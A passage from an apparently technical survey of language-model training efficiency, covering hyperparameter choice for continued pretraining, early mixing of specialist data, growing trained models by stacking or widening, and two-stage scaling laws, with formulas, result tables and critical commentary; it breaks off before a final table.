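A developer who downloads a checkpoint must still choose a learning rate and batch size for further training. Testing many combinations on a large model takes a lot of compute, and settings meant for a new model may be far too aggressive. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (Zhou, Diao et al., 2026) proposes choosing both settings based on the checkpoint's loss on the new data.

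They first trained models with 100 million and 500 million parameters on the new data, with nine combinations of learning rate and batch size. These runs gave a curve for loss against compute,

L = E + a·C^(−γ)

and showed which settings reached each loss with the least compute. As compute grew, the best learning rate fell and the best batch size rose. Next, they measured the checkpoint's loss on the new data before any further training and solved the curve for C:

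C_pre = (a/(L − E))^(1/γ)

A checkpoint's equivalent compute is the compute needed to reach the same loss by training from scratch on the new data. The developer adds the compute planned for the second stage and uses the settings that suit the total.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on 6 trillion tokens, training it on 55 billion more. They also trained it with settings chosen in two simpler ways.

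| Compute attributed to the base model | Learning rate | Batch size | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 256 | 50.4 |
| Equivalent compute | 0.00005 | 768 | 51.3 |
| All of its actual training | 0.00002 | 1,280 | 51.1 |

Ignoring the base model lowered the score by nearly a point for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 1.7 points for a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters. Using equivalent compute instead of actual compute raised the score by only 0.2 points in one case and 0.1 in the other, which could easily be noise. The main gain was in the search, where the small runs used 92% less compute than testing the nine combinations on the 8-billion-parameter model and 73% less than testing them on the mixture-of-experts model.

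By the 6ND rule, the 8-billion-parameter model's first stage took about 2.9 × 10²³ operations, but Zhou and colleagues put its equivalent compute, C_pre, at 7 × 10²⁰, about 400 times less. A reduction that large is hard to believe, because more than four-fifths of the new data was general text. The estimate comes from inverting a curve fitted to much smaller models, which magnifies small errors. It seems safer to use C_pre to choose settings than to treat it as a measure of the base model's usefulness.

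The idea suggests one way to reconcile the findings of Parmar and colleagues with those of Ibrahim and colleagues. A base model has a low loss on familiar text, and therefore a high equivalent compute, which calls for a low learning rate. The same model would look almost untrained on German and could use a high learning rate there.

### Mixing specialist data in from the start

A developer who controls the first stage of training can include specialist data from the beginning instead of leaving them all until continued pretraining, and in experiments from 2026 this often worked better. Researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of either web text alone or web text mixed with up to 5% from a specialist dataset. They then trained both kinds of model on the specialist dataset alone until the loss on held-out specialist text stopped falling. The three specialist datasets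 covered chemistry, written music and mathematical proofs, with about 300 million tokens each.

Early mixing lowered the final loss by 0.8% for chemistry, 1.5% for proofs and 2.0% for music. It matched the best result of the ordinary order with 1.4 to 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. For proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model with early mixing beat a 3-billion-parameter model that had started on web text alone. Early mixing also reduced forgetting of general text in the last stage, because the model began that stage with a lower specialist loss and needed to change less.

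Repetition seems to be the reason. When specialist data makes up 5% of the pretraining mix, the model goes through it more than 30 times, but the surrounding web text keeps the model from memorizing it too quickly. When the model trains on the specialist data alone, it starts to overfit after about five passes. Replaying 10% or 20% web text in the last stage slowed the overfitting but did not close the gap.

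Mixing in specialist data early works poorly when the dataset is very small. With 30 million tokens or fewer, repeating the data over a long pretraining stage became harmful, and the 30-million-token dataset worked better when it was added only for the last tenth of pretraining. The best share of specialist data also falls as pretraining gets longer. In the music experiments, it was 10% for runs under about 30 billion tokens and 2% for runs over 240 billion.

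The benefit of mixing in new data early is a strong reason to plan ahead, but a weaker reason not to reuse an existing model. A developer who can download a good general model for free would have to pay for an entire first stage of training to mix the data in early. In the experiments, a new 1-billion-parameter specialist was estimated to become cheaper overall than an adapted 3-billion-parameter model only after processing about 1 trillion tokens in use.

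### When the base model helps most

How close the new data is to the original data matters a great deal, and it is better to measure this than to guess. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a study with 774 training runs, measured how much 38 languages help one another across 1,444 pairs. Closeness also affects how much of the training mix can be specialist text before the model's general ability suffers. *CMR Scaling Law* (2024) calls this limit the critical mixture ratio. For a 460-million-parameter model, it was 29.8% for financial text and 36.7% for academic papers, which were already more common in the general data than financial text was.

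Reusing a pretrained model helps less as the amount of new data grows. In Hernandez and colleagues' fit, the effective data transferred from pretraining (D_T) grows much more slowly than the fine-tuning data (D_F), so pretraining's share of the total effective data shrinks. A hospital with a few million tokens of medical notes has little choice but to reuse a model, while a laboratory with trillions of tokens of good text in a new language could reasonably consider training from scratch, particularly if it doesn't need the old model's abilities.

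Larger models seem to gain more. The exponent of 0.38 for model size suggests this, and so do Ibrahim and colleagues' results at two sizes. Pretraining on the Pile lowered the loss on SlimPajama by 0.05 for the 9.6-billion-parameter model and by 0.03 for the smaller one, compared with new models trained on the same number of SlimPajama tokens. Without replay, the larger model also forgot slightly less, as its loss on the Pile rose by 0.23, compared with 0.27 for the smaller model. The critical mixture ratio for financial text rose to 34.9% at 940 million parameters. Two sizes in each case are weak evidence for a law, but the agreement is encouraging.

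A checkpoint from before learning-rate decay may be a better starting point for further training than the finished model. Wang, Tissue and colleagues define a checkpoint's loss potential as the amount its loss could still fall through learning-rate decay. They found that checkpoints with more loss potential reached a lower loss on new data, with or without re-warming, so they urge developers to publish a version from before the decay. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, DeepSeek took a pre-decay checkpoint of DeepSeek-V2 and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens with 30% replay, which greatly improved its code and kept most of its ability in ordinary language. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained a model at a constant learning rate on three successive sets of 100 billion tokens, and it forgot almost nothing between them. All three sets came from the same source, so the test doesn't show how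 well a constant rate works when the kind of data changes.

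## Growing a small trained model into a larger one

In model growth, the first stage of training uses a smaller model, which needs less compute per token. Reusing that model can therefore save compute even when the total includes the compute used to train it.

### Why a fixed size wastes compute

The refitted joint loss law shows where growing a model could save compute. The table compares a new 7-billion-parameter model, at successive points in its training, with a model close to the best size for the compute used so far.

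| Tokens so far | Compute so far | Predicted loss of the 7B model | Better use of the same compute | Its predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.457 | 1.75 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 2.387 |
| 126 billion | 5.3 × 10²¹ | 2.180 | None, the size is about right | 2.180 |
| 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²² | 2.084 | 20 billion parameters, 350 billion tokens | 2.068 |

The 7-billion-parameter model is too large for the compute used so far early in training, and too small later. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a large model that its developers enlarged four times during pretraining, also notes that a fixed size is compute-optimal at only one moment. Ideally, a developer would start with a small model and add parameters as training compute accumulates.

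Processing half the tokens at a quarter of the final size would save 37.5% of the compute, as long as the final loss was no higher. We can't use the joint loss law to predict whether it would be higher, because the law describes models trained from scratch.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) offers a more specific hypothesis, that training a model at full depth from the start wastes compute. Networks fit simple patterns early in training and complicated ones later, so some layers of a deep model may use compute long before they are useful. Compute-optimal models get deeper with scale, so the wasted share of compute would grow too.

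### Stacking, interposition and widening

Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, calculates a correction and adds it to its input. A toy model with two layers, which takes a single number as input instead of a list of numbers, illustrates the effect of copying layers. Layer A adds half of its input, and layer B adds 1.

| Method | Layers | Values after each layer, starting from 2 |
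|---|---|---|
| Base model | A, B | 3, 4 |
| Stacking | A, B, A, B | 3, 4, 6, 7 |
| Interposition | A, A, B, B | 3, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 |
| Inserting layers that add zero | A, 0, B, 0 | 3, 3, 4, 4 |

Widening makes each layer larger instead. For example, a layer might have one internal unit that multiplies the input by 3, and an outgoing weight that multiplies the result by 0.5. An input of 2 gives 6 and then 3. Copying the unit and splitting the outgoing weight into 0.25 and 0.25 widens the layer. Both units now produce 6, and the output is still 3. Doubling a model's width roughly quadruples its parameters because the weight matrices grow in both dimensions, whereas doubling its depth only doubles the parameters in the layers.

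The zero layers and the split unit are both function-preserving, meaning that F(x) = f(x) for every input x, where f is the base model and F is the grown one. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) introduced such transformations so that researchers who train many networks in a row would not have to start each one from scratch. A model grown this way starts at the base model's loss, whereas stacking changes the output (from 4 to 7 in the toy case) and makes the loss jump.

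A model that starts at a good loss can still learn badly afterwards. In the widened toy layer, the two units have the same incoming and outgoing weights, so training changes both in the same way and they stay identical. *SPARKLING* (2026) calls this a symmetry lock. Splitting 0.5 into 0.2 and 0.3 would break the symmetry. In the paper's experiments, exact copying recovered more slowly and ended at a higher loss than other ways of filling in the new weights, even though it was the only one that preserved the output. Layers that add zero can have a similar problem. If every weight in a new layer is zero, a small change to any one of them leaves the output at zero, so the gradients are zero and the layer doesn't learn. Most function-preserving methods therefore set only some of the weights to zero.

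In *Stacking Your Transformers*, Du and colleagues tested whether preserving the base model's function helps by adding 20% random noise to a width-growth method designed to preserve it. After 40 billion training tokens, the noisy version's perplexity was 0.27 lower than the original's and its average accuracy was 0.41 points higher. (Their appendix shows that the original didn't preserve the function exactly either, because the normalization steps inside the model change with width.) *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) likewise found that a grown model can finish well without keeping the base model's performance at the start. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) found that the best starting point for width growth depended on the conditions of the later training.

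### From BERT to staged training

In 2019, Gong and colleagues used stacking to train BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They trained a 3-layer model for 50,000 steps, doubled it to 6 layers for another 70,000, and doubled it again to 12 layers for the last 280,000. If compute is proportional to depth, this takes 18% less compute than training all 12 layers for 400,000 steps. They attributed the method's success to BERT's lower and upper layers attending to text in similar ways, which makes a copy of the lower layers a sensible starting point for the upper ones.

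In *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models*, Shen, Walsh and colleagues (2022) tried to enlarge a model without changing its loss. To add depth, they inserted layers that add zero. To add width, they put two copies of each weight matrix on the diagonal of a larger one, with zeros elsewhere. They also wanted the grown model's loss to fall from then on as fast as that of a large model trained from scratch to the same loss.

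Shen and colleagues grew the optimizer's running averages of past gradients along with the model's weights. The optimizer uses these averages to decide how far to move each parameter, and resetting them to zero made training very unstable. The researchers also set the learning rate to the value a large model trained from scratch would have been using when it reached the same loss.

The slope of the loss curve can be used to decide when to grow a model. Growing too early misses the period when the small model's loss falls fastest per unit of compute, and growing too late uses compute on a model whose loss has nearly stopped falling. In tests, the threshold slope for growing didn't depend on model size, so a developer can measure it on small models.

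The table shows how much compute they saved in reaching the loss of a new 768-million-parameter model, depending on how long the new model had trained.

| Training of the new model | Tokens per parameter | Width doubled once | Depth doubled once | Depth doubled twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 steps | 3.4 | 22.5% | 37.0% | 30.0% |
| 10,000 steps | 6.8 | 7.3% | 11.0% | 14.5% |
| 14,000 steps | 9.6 | 5.2% | 6.1% | 10.4% |

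In the last column, the saving equals about 1,500 steps in every row, as expected if the grown model joins the new model's loss curve further along. The head start is then a fixed amount of compute, so its share of the total shrinks as training gets longer, as in the ideal case of continued pretraining. Even the longest run used only half of Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, so the result was not very encouraging for anyone training a modern model.

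### Four ways to fill in the new weights

Du and colleagues compared growth methods under the same conditions to find which works best. They sorted earlier methods into four types: copying old weights, learning a formula that maps old weights to new ones, adding new weights with some set to zero, and adding random weights behind a mask that is gradually removed. They tested each type for growth in depth and in width, expanding the 400-million-parameter base model described earlier to 1.1 billion parameters. The compute figures include training the base model.

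| Method | Final loss | Speedup | Compute compared with a new model at equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, copied (stacking) | 2.151 | 49.1% | 33% less |
| Depth, learned | 2.156 | 48.6% | 33% less |
| Depth, partly zero | Not available | 46.6% | 32% less |
| Depth, random | 2.258 | −25.7% | 35% more |
| Width, copied | 2.209 | −0.7% | 1% more |
| Width, random | 2.227 | −13.8% | 16% more |
| Width, learned | 2.233 | −15.4% | 18% more |
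| Width, partly zero | 2.249 | −17.9% | 22% more |
| New model | 2.204 | 0% | Same |

Stacking performed best, narrowly ahead of the partly zero method, which also copied layers but set their final outputs to zero so that the function stayed the same. Preserving the function therefore made little difference here. Growing in depth rather than width had a large effect. The test may have been unfair to the random method, which was designed for many small growth steps, because Du and colleagues used one large step.

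Stacking also sped up the training of larger models. The 7-billion-parameter model that matched 300 billion tokens of ordinary training with the compute of 194 billion was grown from a base model with a quarter of its layers, trained on 10 billion tokens. Its speedup was 40.8% at 160 billion tokens and above 50% at 220 and 280 billion. A 3-billion-parameter model had a similar speedup, 54.5% at 240 billion tokens, and scored 2.1 points higher on average than one trained from scratch.

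These savings are too large to be the kind of head start that Shen and colleagues found. Training the base of the 7-billion-parameter model took as much compute as training the full-size model on 2.5 billion tokens, yet growth saved as much compute as training it on 106 billion. Either stacking puts the model on a better training path that lasts through the second stage, or the comparison exaggerates the gain. Du and colleagues showed that the gain depends on trained weights. Stacking copies of an untrained model gave no benefit over ordinary initialization, while 1 billion tokens of first-stage training were enough for a clear speedup.

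The comparison may well exaggerate the benefit of growing, because the models' learning rates had not finished decaying. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, training a model of this size on 300 billion tokens instead of 194 billion lowers the loss by only 0.023 nats. Decaying the learning rate can change the loss by more than that, and it may not help both models equally.

### When to grow, and by how much

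To find the best time to grow, Du and colleagues trained base models on 0 to 50 billion tokens, stacked them to three final sizes, and compared the losses at fixed total compute. Each set of runs had a clear best D1, and they fitted the formula

log₁₀ D1 = 0.88·log₁₀ N + 163.27/log₁₀ C − 5.74

where N is the final number of parameters and C is the total compute. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion tokens, C is 8.4 × 10²², and the formula gives

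log₁₀ D1 = 8.66 + 7.12 − 5.74 = 10.05

which is a D1 of about 11 billion tokens. With g = 4, the first stage would take 0.14% of the compute. For an 8-billion-parameter model and 15 trillion tokens, the answer is even lower, at 6.6 billion, because the middle term shrinks as C grows. It seems odd that a developer with seven times as many tokens should train the base model for less time. The largest model behind the formula had 3 billion parameters, so both examples are extrapolations.

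They tried growth factors from 2 to 24 at 1.1 billion parameters and from 4 to 32 at 3 billion. They got the best results between 2 and 4 and suggested using 4. A two-layer base grown 16-fold still beat a model trained from scratch, but a one-layer base did worse than training from scratch. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* reached a more cautious conclusion. Doubling gave the most reliable speedup, and training from scratch was more efficient beyond some maximum growth factor. The gains were largest below 20 tokens per parameter and shrank with longer training.

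Du and colleagues also found that growing a model directly from 6 to 24 layers gave 2.4 points more average accuracy than stopping at 12 layers on the way, as Gong and colleagues had done with BERT. They also tested repeating only some of a six-layer base model's layers. Repeating just the first three was worse than training from scratch, while repeating just the last three worked almost as well as repeating all six.

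### Do the gains last?

Kaddour and colleagues had objected to this kind of result in 2023, arguing that gains from efficient training methods fade with longer training and that comparisons made before the learning rate has decayed can show gains that aren't real. Of the methods they tested, only stacking consistently gave a lower training loss than ordinary training, and that advantage had nearly disappeared by the end of their longest runs.

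The summary "no gain" simplifies the task results. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the stacked BERT model scored 0.3 points below the ordinary one after 6 hours of training, 0.6 above after 12 hours and 1.1 above after 24. On the harder SuperGLUE, the two scored about the same after 24 hours (58.7 against 58.6). Each setting had only three runs, with standard deviations of up to 2 points, so I would not read much into either result.

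Du and colleagues answered the first objection with a much longer run. They grew a 410-million-parameter model and trained it on 750 billion tokens, about 1,800 per parameter. The speedup was 53.1% at 400 billion tokens and 31.0% at 700 billion, which means 35% and then 24% less compute. The percentage fell, as Kaddour and colleagues would expect, but the compute saved rose from the equivalent of training on about 139 billion tokens to 166 billion. Du and colleagues fitted a curve to the shrinking loss gap and concluded that a useful gain would remain after 8 trillion tokens. But that is more than ten times the length of their run, and Liew and Kato later saw the loss of stacked models level off until new models overtook them.

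The run did not resolve the second objection because its learning rate had not fully decayed either. Later experiments that finished the decay and counted the base model's compute provide better evidence.

### Growing a model that has already trained for a long time

Du and colleagues grew models that were early in training, but a laboratory's spare checkpoints have usually been trained for much longer. Wang and colleagues studied growth from long-trained checkpoints, using mixture-of-experts models, and concluded that these checkpoints need interposition rather than stacking.

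Their argument starts from the average size of the weights in each layer. This is the same in every layer of an untrained model, but training makes it rise with depth. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in several published models too. In their 20-layer base model, the average rose from 0.0323 in the first layer to 0.0356 in the last. Stacking puts a copy of the first layer directly after the last one, so the average falls back to 0.0323, a drop about ten times the usual difference between neighbouring layers. Traces of this drop remained after 16,000 more training steps. Interposition keeps the rise smooth because it puts each copy next to its original.

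A 3-billion-parameter model with 700 million active parameters was grown at different points in its training. The two methods' results began to differ at about 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, the compute-optimal budget at 20 tokens per active parameter. Beyond that point, interposition gave a lower loss and higher accuracy. It also did better in a test with a 17-billion-parameter model trained with 13 times its compute-optimal budget.

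Other researchers have not found the same advantage for interposition. When Du and colleagues grew an 8-layer model to 24 layers, interposition matched stacking at first and then fell behind. Their explanation was that stacking preserves more of the original links between neighbouring layers. With three layers, stacking gives 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, which keeps four of the original links among its five. Interposition gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, which keeps only two. Their base model had seen roughly 20 tokens per parameter, near the boundary that Wang and colleagues identified, where neither method should have much of an advantage. *InfiX-V1* reports no clear gain from interposition either. Its developers stacked two copies but trimmed the top of the lower copy and the bottom of the upper one, which should also reduce the step in weight size. The order of the copies probably matters less than whether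 the developer adds depth or width.

For their comparison at equal additional compute, Wang and colleagues grew checkpoints from the 3-billion-parameter run to 6 billion parameters and trained each for another 3 × 10²⁰ operations.

| Base model's training steps | Accuracy at the start of the second stage | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new model) | 30.6% | 38.8% |
| 8,000 | 35.7% | 42.1% |
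| 32,000 | 39.1% | 46.8% |
| 64,000 | 43.3% | 47.8% |
| 88,000 | 46.4% | 49.0% |
| 96,000 | 46.2% | 48.5% |

A longer first stage helped, but with diminishing returns, and the last 32,000 steps added less than a point. The last checkpoints were also saved during learning-rate decay, and all the grown models restarted at the same constant rate, which may not have suited those checkpoints.

Wang and colleagues ran a test with total compute held fixed, and growth did about as well as training from scratch. Growing after 32,000 steps gave 48.2%, and growing after 64,000 steps gave 46.1%. They advise spending at least about as much compute after growth as before it.

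The largest run started with a 17-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens. Its depth was then doubled. After another 300 billion tokens, the number of experts was doubled, which brought the model to 70 billion parameters, and it was trained on a final 100 billion tokens. Its average accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 58.0% for a model trained from scratch with only the same extra compute. This 6.2-point difference is the 10.6% relative gain in the paper's abstract.

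This is a fair measure for someone who already has the 17-billion-parameter model. But that model scored about 58.6% before it grew, which is higher than the new model's score. The run did not compare the grown model with a new 70-billion-parameter model given the full compute of both stages. The smaller experiments suggest that the two would perform about equally well.

### Starting from no layers at all

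In *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, Bu (2025) trained models with zero or one layer for 80% of the planned steps, then expanded them to full depth for the remaining 20%. A zero-layer model has only the embeddings and the output table, so it predicts the next token from little more than the current one.

The largest had 60 layers and 7 billion parameters after growth, and its final loss was within 0.2% of a model trained at full size throughout. For a zero-layer start with 0.15 billion parameters, the compute relative to the full run is

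0.8 × 0.15/7 + 0.2 = 0.22

so growth saved nearly 80%, with the small model included. As a check, Bu trained a new full-size model for only the last 20% of the steps, with its own complete schedule. It ended at a clearly higher loss, so the cheap first stage had contributed something.

This contradicts Du and colleagues' advice on both timing and growth factor. The learning-rate schedule explains part of the disagreement. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, a grown model could catch up with the full-size one if it was grown before about 80% of the way through the run. With the cosine schedule that Du and colleagues used, it failed to catch up if it was grown at about the halfway point or later.

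Bu's theory accounts for this. It treats training as a simpler, convex problem, where the loss has a single valley, and estimates the gap between growth and full-size training as

gap = H·(L_small − L_large) + (r_new² − r_random²)/(2S)

S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, and H is the share of S that falls before growth. L_small and L_large are the best losses the small and large models could reach. The r terms measure how far the new layers' weights start from their best values, under the chosen initialization and under a random one. Halfway through a cosine schedule, H is about 0.8. With warmup-stable-decay, H reaches that level after three-quarters of the run, so the two limits that Bu observed correspond to similar values of H.

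The formula predicts the size of the gap much less accurately. With randomly initialized layers, the second term is zero and the first should be large, because a model with no layers has a far higher best loss than one with 60, but the measured gap was tiny.

Repeated data may have made the 80% saving easier to achieve. By Bu's ratio of tokens to steps, his full runs with 124 million parameters covered about 320 billion tokens. His dataset, OpenWebText, holds only about 9 billion, so the models read it some 35 times. On new text, the refitted law predicts that training on a fifth as many tokens would raise the final loss by about 0.10. After so many repeats, the full-size model had much less to gain from its extra training. These runs therefore don't establish that the method would save 80% on fresh text, which would be an extraordinary result.

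### Shrinking and padding the old weights

Width growth has done worse than depth growth in most of these comparisons, but it is useful when developers have already trained small models for tuning. They often tune the learning rate on small models and transfer it to a large one using μP, a set of scaling rules. In *Warmstarting for Scaling Language Models*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2024) asked whether the small models' weights could be useful as well.

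Their method places each small weight matrix in the corner of a larger one, fills the rest with zeros, multiplies everything by 0.4, and adds the random numbers that μP would use for a new model:

W_large = 0.4·pad(W_small) + noise

Growing the model multiplies each old weight by 0.4 and adds noise, so a weight of 2 becomes 0.8 plus noise. New weights are just noise. Shrinking the old weights keeps them from overwhelming the new ones. With factors above 0.6, the values inside the model became unstable as the width grew.

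Mallik and colleagues grew models with 5 to 22 million parameters to as many as 120 million and trained them on 20 tokens per parameter. Loss jumped at the moment of growth, so the grown models didn't keep the small models' loss. They still always started at a lower loss than models trained from scratch, and their loss fell faster at first. Their final loss was sometimes lower and otherwise about the same. The comparison leaves out the small models' compute, which is reasonable here because tuning required training them anyway.

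### A large model grown in four steps

InfiX-V1, released in November 2026, is the largest recent example. The finished model has 209 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active, and was trained on 13.4 trillion tokens. Its developers first raised the number of active experts, then added layers by stacking, then copied the most-used experts with a little noise added, and then raised the number of active experts again.

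After the developers activated more of the existing experts, the loss rose slightly for a few steps and then fell below its previous trend. Stacking made the loss jump clearly, but it recovered before a 100-step warmup ended. The copied experts took much longer to become useful. In a separate test with a 16-billion-parameter model, depth growth raised average benchmark scores by 4.8 points and width growth raised them by 0.7, compared with continuing to train at the same size with equal compute.

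Nobody trained a full-size InfiX-V1 from scratch for comparison. The report's claim of eight times as much "intelligence per compute" as the next-best model compares it with other companies' models, which also differ in data and design. The evidence for growth itself comes from smaller experiments. *InfiX-V1* compares depth-grown and new models of the same final sizes, with fully decayed learning rates and the base model's compute included. These are the conditions that earlier work had lacked. The fitted laws are

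new models: L = 2.426·C^(−0.0597)

grown models: L = 2.394·C^(−0.0597)

with C in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. To find the saving, set the two losses equal:

2.394·C_grown^(−0.0597) = 2.426·C_new^(−0.0597)

C_grown/C_new = (2.394/2.426)^(1/0.0597) = 0.987^16.75 ≈ 0.80

Growth therefore reaches the same loss with about 20% less compute, a speedup of 25%. The two coefficients differ by only 1.3%, but the small exponent magnifies the difference. If the second coefficient were 2.400 instead of 2.394, the saving would fall to 16.5%.

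Neither law has an irreducible loss E, so both predict that the loss approaches zero as compute grows. This matters little within the range of the experiments, where the 20% is the horizontal distance between two measured curves, but it matters more for larger compute budgets. The fit also gives both laws the same exponent, so the predicted saving is exactly 20% at every scale, even if the real advantage grows or shrinks.

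There is some evidence that the advantage of growing a model increases with scale. Bu fitted separate exponents and found that loss fell faster with compute for grown models. They were three to five times more efficient, and the gain increased with size, though his largest model in those fits had 2 billion parameters. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) suggests a possible mechanism. In ordinary deep models, many of the later layers contribute little to the output, while models grown gradually in depth make more use of them and do better on reasoning tests. If so, growth would do more than save compute at the start, and its advantage could persist through long training. Testing this would require runs at several sizes, with the learning rate fully decayed and no repeated text, and a separate exponent and loss floor fitted for each method.

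## How the length of the first training run changes what the second one gains

Du and colleagues grew their base models after a brief first stage, while Wang and colleagues got better grown models from bases that had trained for longer. Comparing these findings requires varying the lengths of both stages independently, which Liew and Kato, of the Japanese company SB Intuitions, did in October 2025 in a paper first called *From Acceleration to Saturation*.

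### A grid of two-stage runs

They trained base models of six sizes, from 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text. They estimate that only about 0.3% of the source collection was code or mathematics. For continued pretraining, they switched to a collection of either code or mathematical web pages. For growth, they doubled the model's size by stacking or widening it and kept the same web text, so only the size changed.

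For each method, they used a base model with 0.1 billion parameters and recorded the final loss for all 25 combinations of five D1 values and five D2 values. They repeated this with 25% replay, with fourfold stacking, and with checkpoints saved before the learning rate decayed. The project took more than 450 runs, which they estimate cost about $10,000. They measured every loss on held-out text of the kind used in the second stage, so the results don't cover forgetting.

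### Building the two-stage law

For any one base model, the loss followed an ordinary power law in second-stage tokens:

L = K·D2^(−a) + E

Liew and Kato then compared the curves for different values of D1. Both K and a changed in a regular way. K was lower for longer-trained base models and followed its own power law:

K = A·D1^(−α1)

The exponent a was also lower for longer-trained base models, and each tenfold increase in D1 reduced it by about the same amount:

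a = α2 − α3·log D1

Here log is the natural logarithm. Putting both expressions into the power law gives

L = A·D1^(−α1)·D2^(−α2 + α3·log D1) + E

A longer first stage therefore has two opposite effects. The factor D1^(−α1) lowers the whole curve, so the second stage starts at a lower loss. The interaction term, α3·log D1, flattens the curve, so each further increase in D2 removes a smaller share of the remaining loss. Liew and Kato call this flattening "saturation".

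The table shows how the exponent on D2 falls, using the coefficients from their fits across all model sizes. For stacking, α2 is 0.119 and α3 is 0.003. For continued pretraining on code, they are 0.126 and 0.001. (The coefficients printed for the 0.1-billion-parameter stacking runs alone give an exponent of about zero at a D1 of 1 billion, which can't be right, because the losses clearly fell.)

| First-stage tokens | Exponent on D2, stacking | Cut in the token term from ten times the D2 | Exponent on D2, code | Cut in the token term from ten times the D2 |
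|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.057 | 12.3% | 0.105 | 21.5% |
| 10 billion | 0.050 | 10.9% | 0.103 | 21.1% |
| 100 billion | 0.043 | 9.4% | 0.101 | 20.7% |
| 1 trillion | 0.036 | 8.0% | 0.098 | 20.3% |
| 10 trillion | 0.029 | 6.5% | 0.096 | 19.8% |

The token term is the part of the loss that depends on D1 and D2. Stacking saturates much faster than continued pretraining on code, where saturation is small enough to overlook. The rows above 100 billion tokens are extrapolations, since the longest base run used about 74 billion.

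To see both effects together, compare two stacked models, one with a D1 of 10 billion and the other with a D1 of 100 billion. With the same coefficients, and with A at 33.394 and α1 at 0.087, the token term is:

| Second-stage tokens | D1 of 10 billion | D1 of 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1.427 | 1.369 |
| 100 billion | 1.272 | 1.240 |
| 1 trillion | 1.134 | 1.123 |
| 10 trillion | 1.011 | 1.017 |

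The longer-trained base leads by 0.058 at first and by 0.011 at a trillion tokens. By 10 trillion it has fallen behind.

### Rival forms

Liew and Kato compared their law with four others. They fitted the main forms to all but one of the runs, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for every run. The table gives the typical error for the 0.1-billion-parameter base model.

| Form | Formula for L − E | Code | Mathematics | Widening | Stacking |
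|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | A·D1^(−α1)·D2^(−α2 + α3·log D1) | 0.0016 | 0.0017 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 |
| No interaction | A·D1^(−α1)·D2^(−α2) | 0.0021 | 0.0031 | 0.0048 | 0.0078 |
| Hybrid | (A·D1^(−α1) + F)·D2^(−α2) | 0.0022 | 0.0033 | 0.0048 | 0.0077 |
| Additive | A·D1^(−α1) + F·D2^(−α2) | 0.0039 | 0.0074 | 0.0099 | 0.0103 |
| One continuous run | A·(D1 + D2)^(−α) | 0.0213 | 0.0235 | 0.032 | 0.025 |

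The interaction form had the lowest error in all eight settings, including those with replay and with pre-decay checkpoints. The hybrid and additive forms have as many adjustable constants, so greater flexibility doesn't explain its lower error. Its errors are not far above the random variation between repeated runs, which was about 0.0013 in a similar experiment. The advantage is large for stacking and modest for code, where dropping the interaction raises the error only from 0.0016 to 0.0021.

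The rival forms fail because the measured curves for stacking converged faster than either form predicts. In the additive form, the loss gap between two base models stays the same however long the second stage lasts. In the hybrid form, which Barnett used for small datasets, the gap shrinks only in proportion to the loss above E.

The continuous form is a weaker opponent than it looks. It counts a token of web text as worth a token of code, or a token seen by the small model as worth one seen by the large model, and nobody would expect either to hold exactly. It also has a property that matters for interpreting saturation. If reuse were perfect, the slope of the second-stage curve on logarithmic axes would be

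α·D2/(D1 + D2)

When D1 equals D2, the slope is only half of α, because doubling D2 increases the total number of tokens by 50%. A longer first stage therefore flattens the second-stage curve even if the model has lost none of its ability to learn. In a perfect continuation, the slope recovers as D2 outgrows D1 and the curves merge without crossing, whereas under the interaction law the slope never recovers, so the curves must cross.

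### Adding model size

To include the number of parameters, Liew and Kato added the usual term from the joint loss law:

L = A·D1^(−α1)·D2^(−α2 + α3·log D1) + B/N^β + E

For growth, N is the model's size before doubling, and the fitted B absorbs the factor of two. A law fitted without the 10% of runs with the lowest losses still predicted those runs well.

In the code experiments, new models trained only on code had a B of 27.286, a β of 0.234 and an E of 0.105. For models that started on web text, the values were 27.234, 0.238 and 0.105. Pretraining on web text therefore changed almost nothing except the token term, as one would hope if the law describes something real.

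However, I see two reasons to be careful with extrapolation. First, the interaction depends on D1 alone, not on D1 relative to N. Ten billion tokens is heavy overtraining for a model with 15 million parameters and only half the usual ratio of tokens to parameters for one with a billion, yet the law flattens both curves equally. Second, the fitted floor for web text is just 0.041 nats, compared with 1.82 in the refitted Chinchilla law. Different text and vocabularies could explain some of the difference, but a floor near zero would mean that web text is almost perfectly predictable. The Chinchilla refits showed that a fit with the wrong floor can match the existing runs and still predict the loss poorly at larger scales.

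### Does the less-trained base ever win?

The interaction law predicts exactly where the curves cross. Raising log D1 by one changes the logarithm of the token term by

−α1 + α3·log D2

This is negative when D2 is small, so a longer first stage helps. It reaches zero at D2 = e^(α1/α3), and beyond that a longer first stage hurts. With the printed stacking coefficients, the crossing is at e^29, or about 3.9 trillion tokens. But α3 is printed as 0.003, which could be rounded from anything between 0.0025 and 0.0035. Because of that rounding alone, the crossing could be anywhere from about 62 billion tokens to more than 1,000 trillion.

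Liew and Kato looked for the crossing by training stacked models for much longer. These are the losses of a 0.5-billion-parameter model grown to 1 billion:

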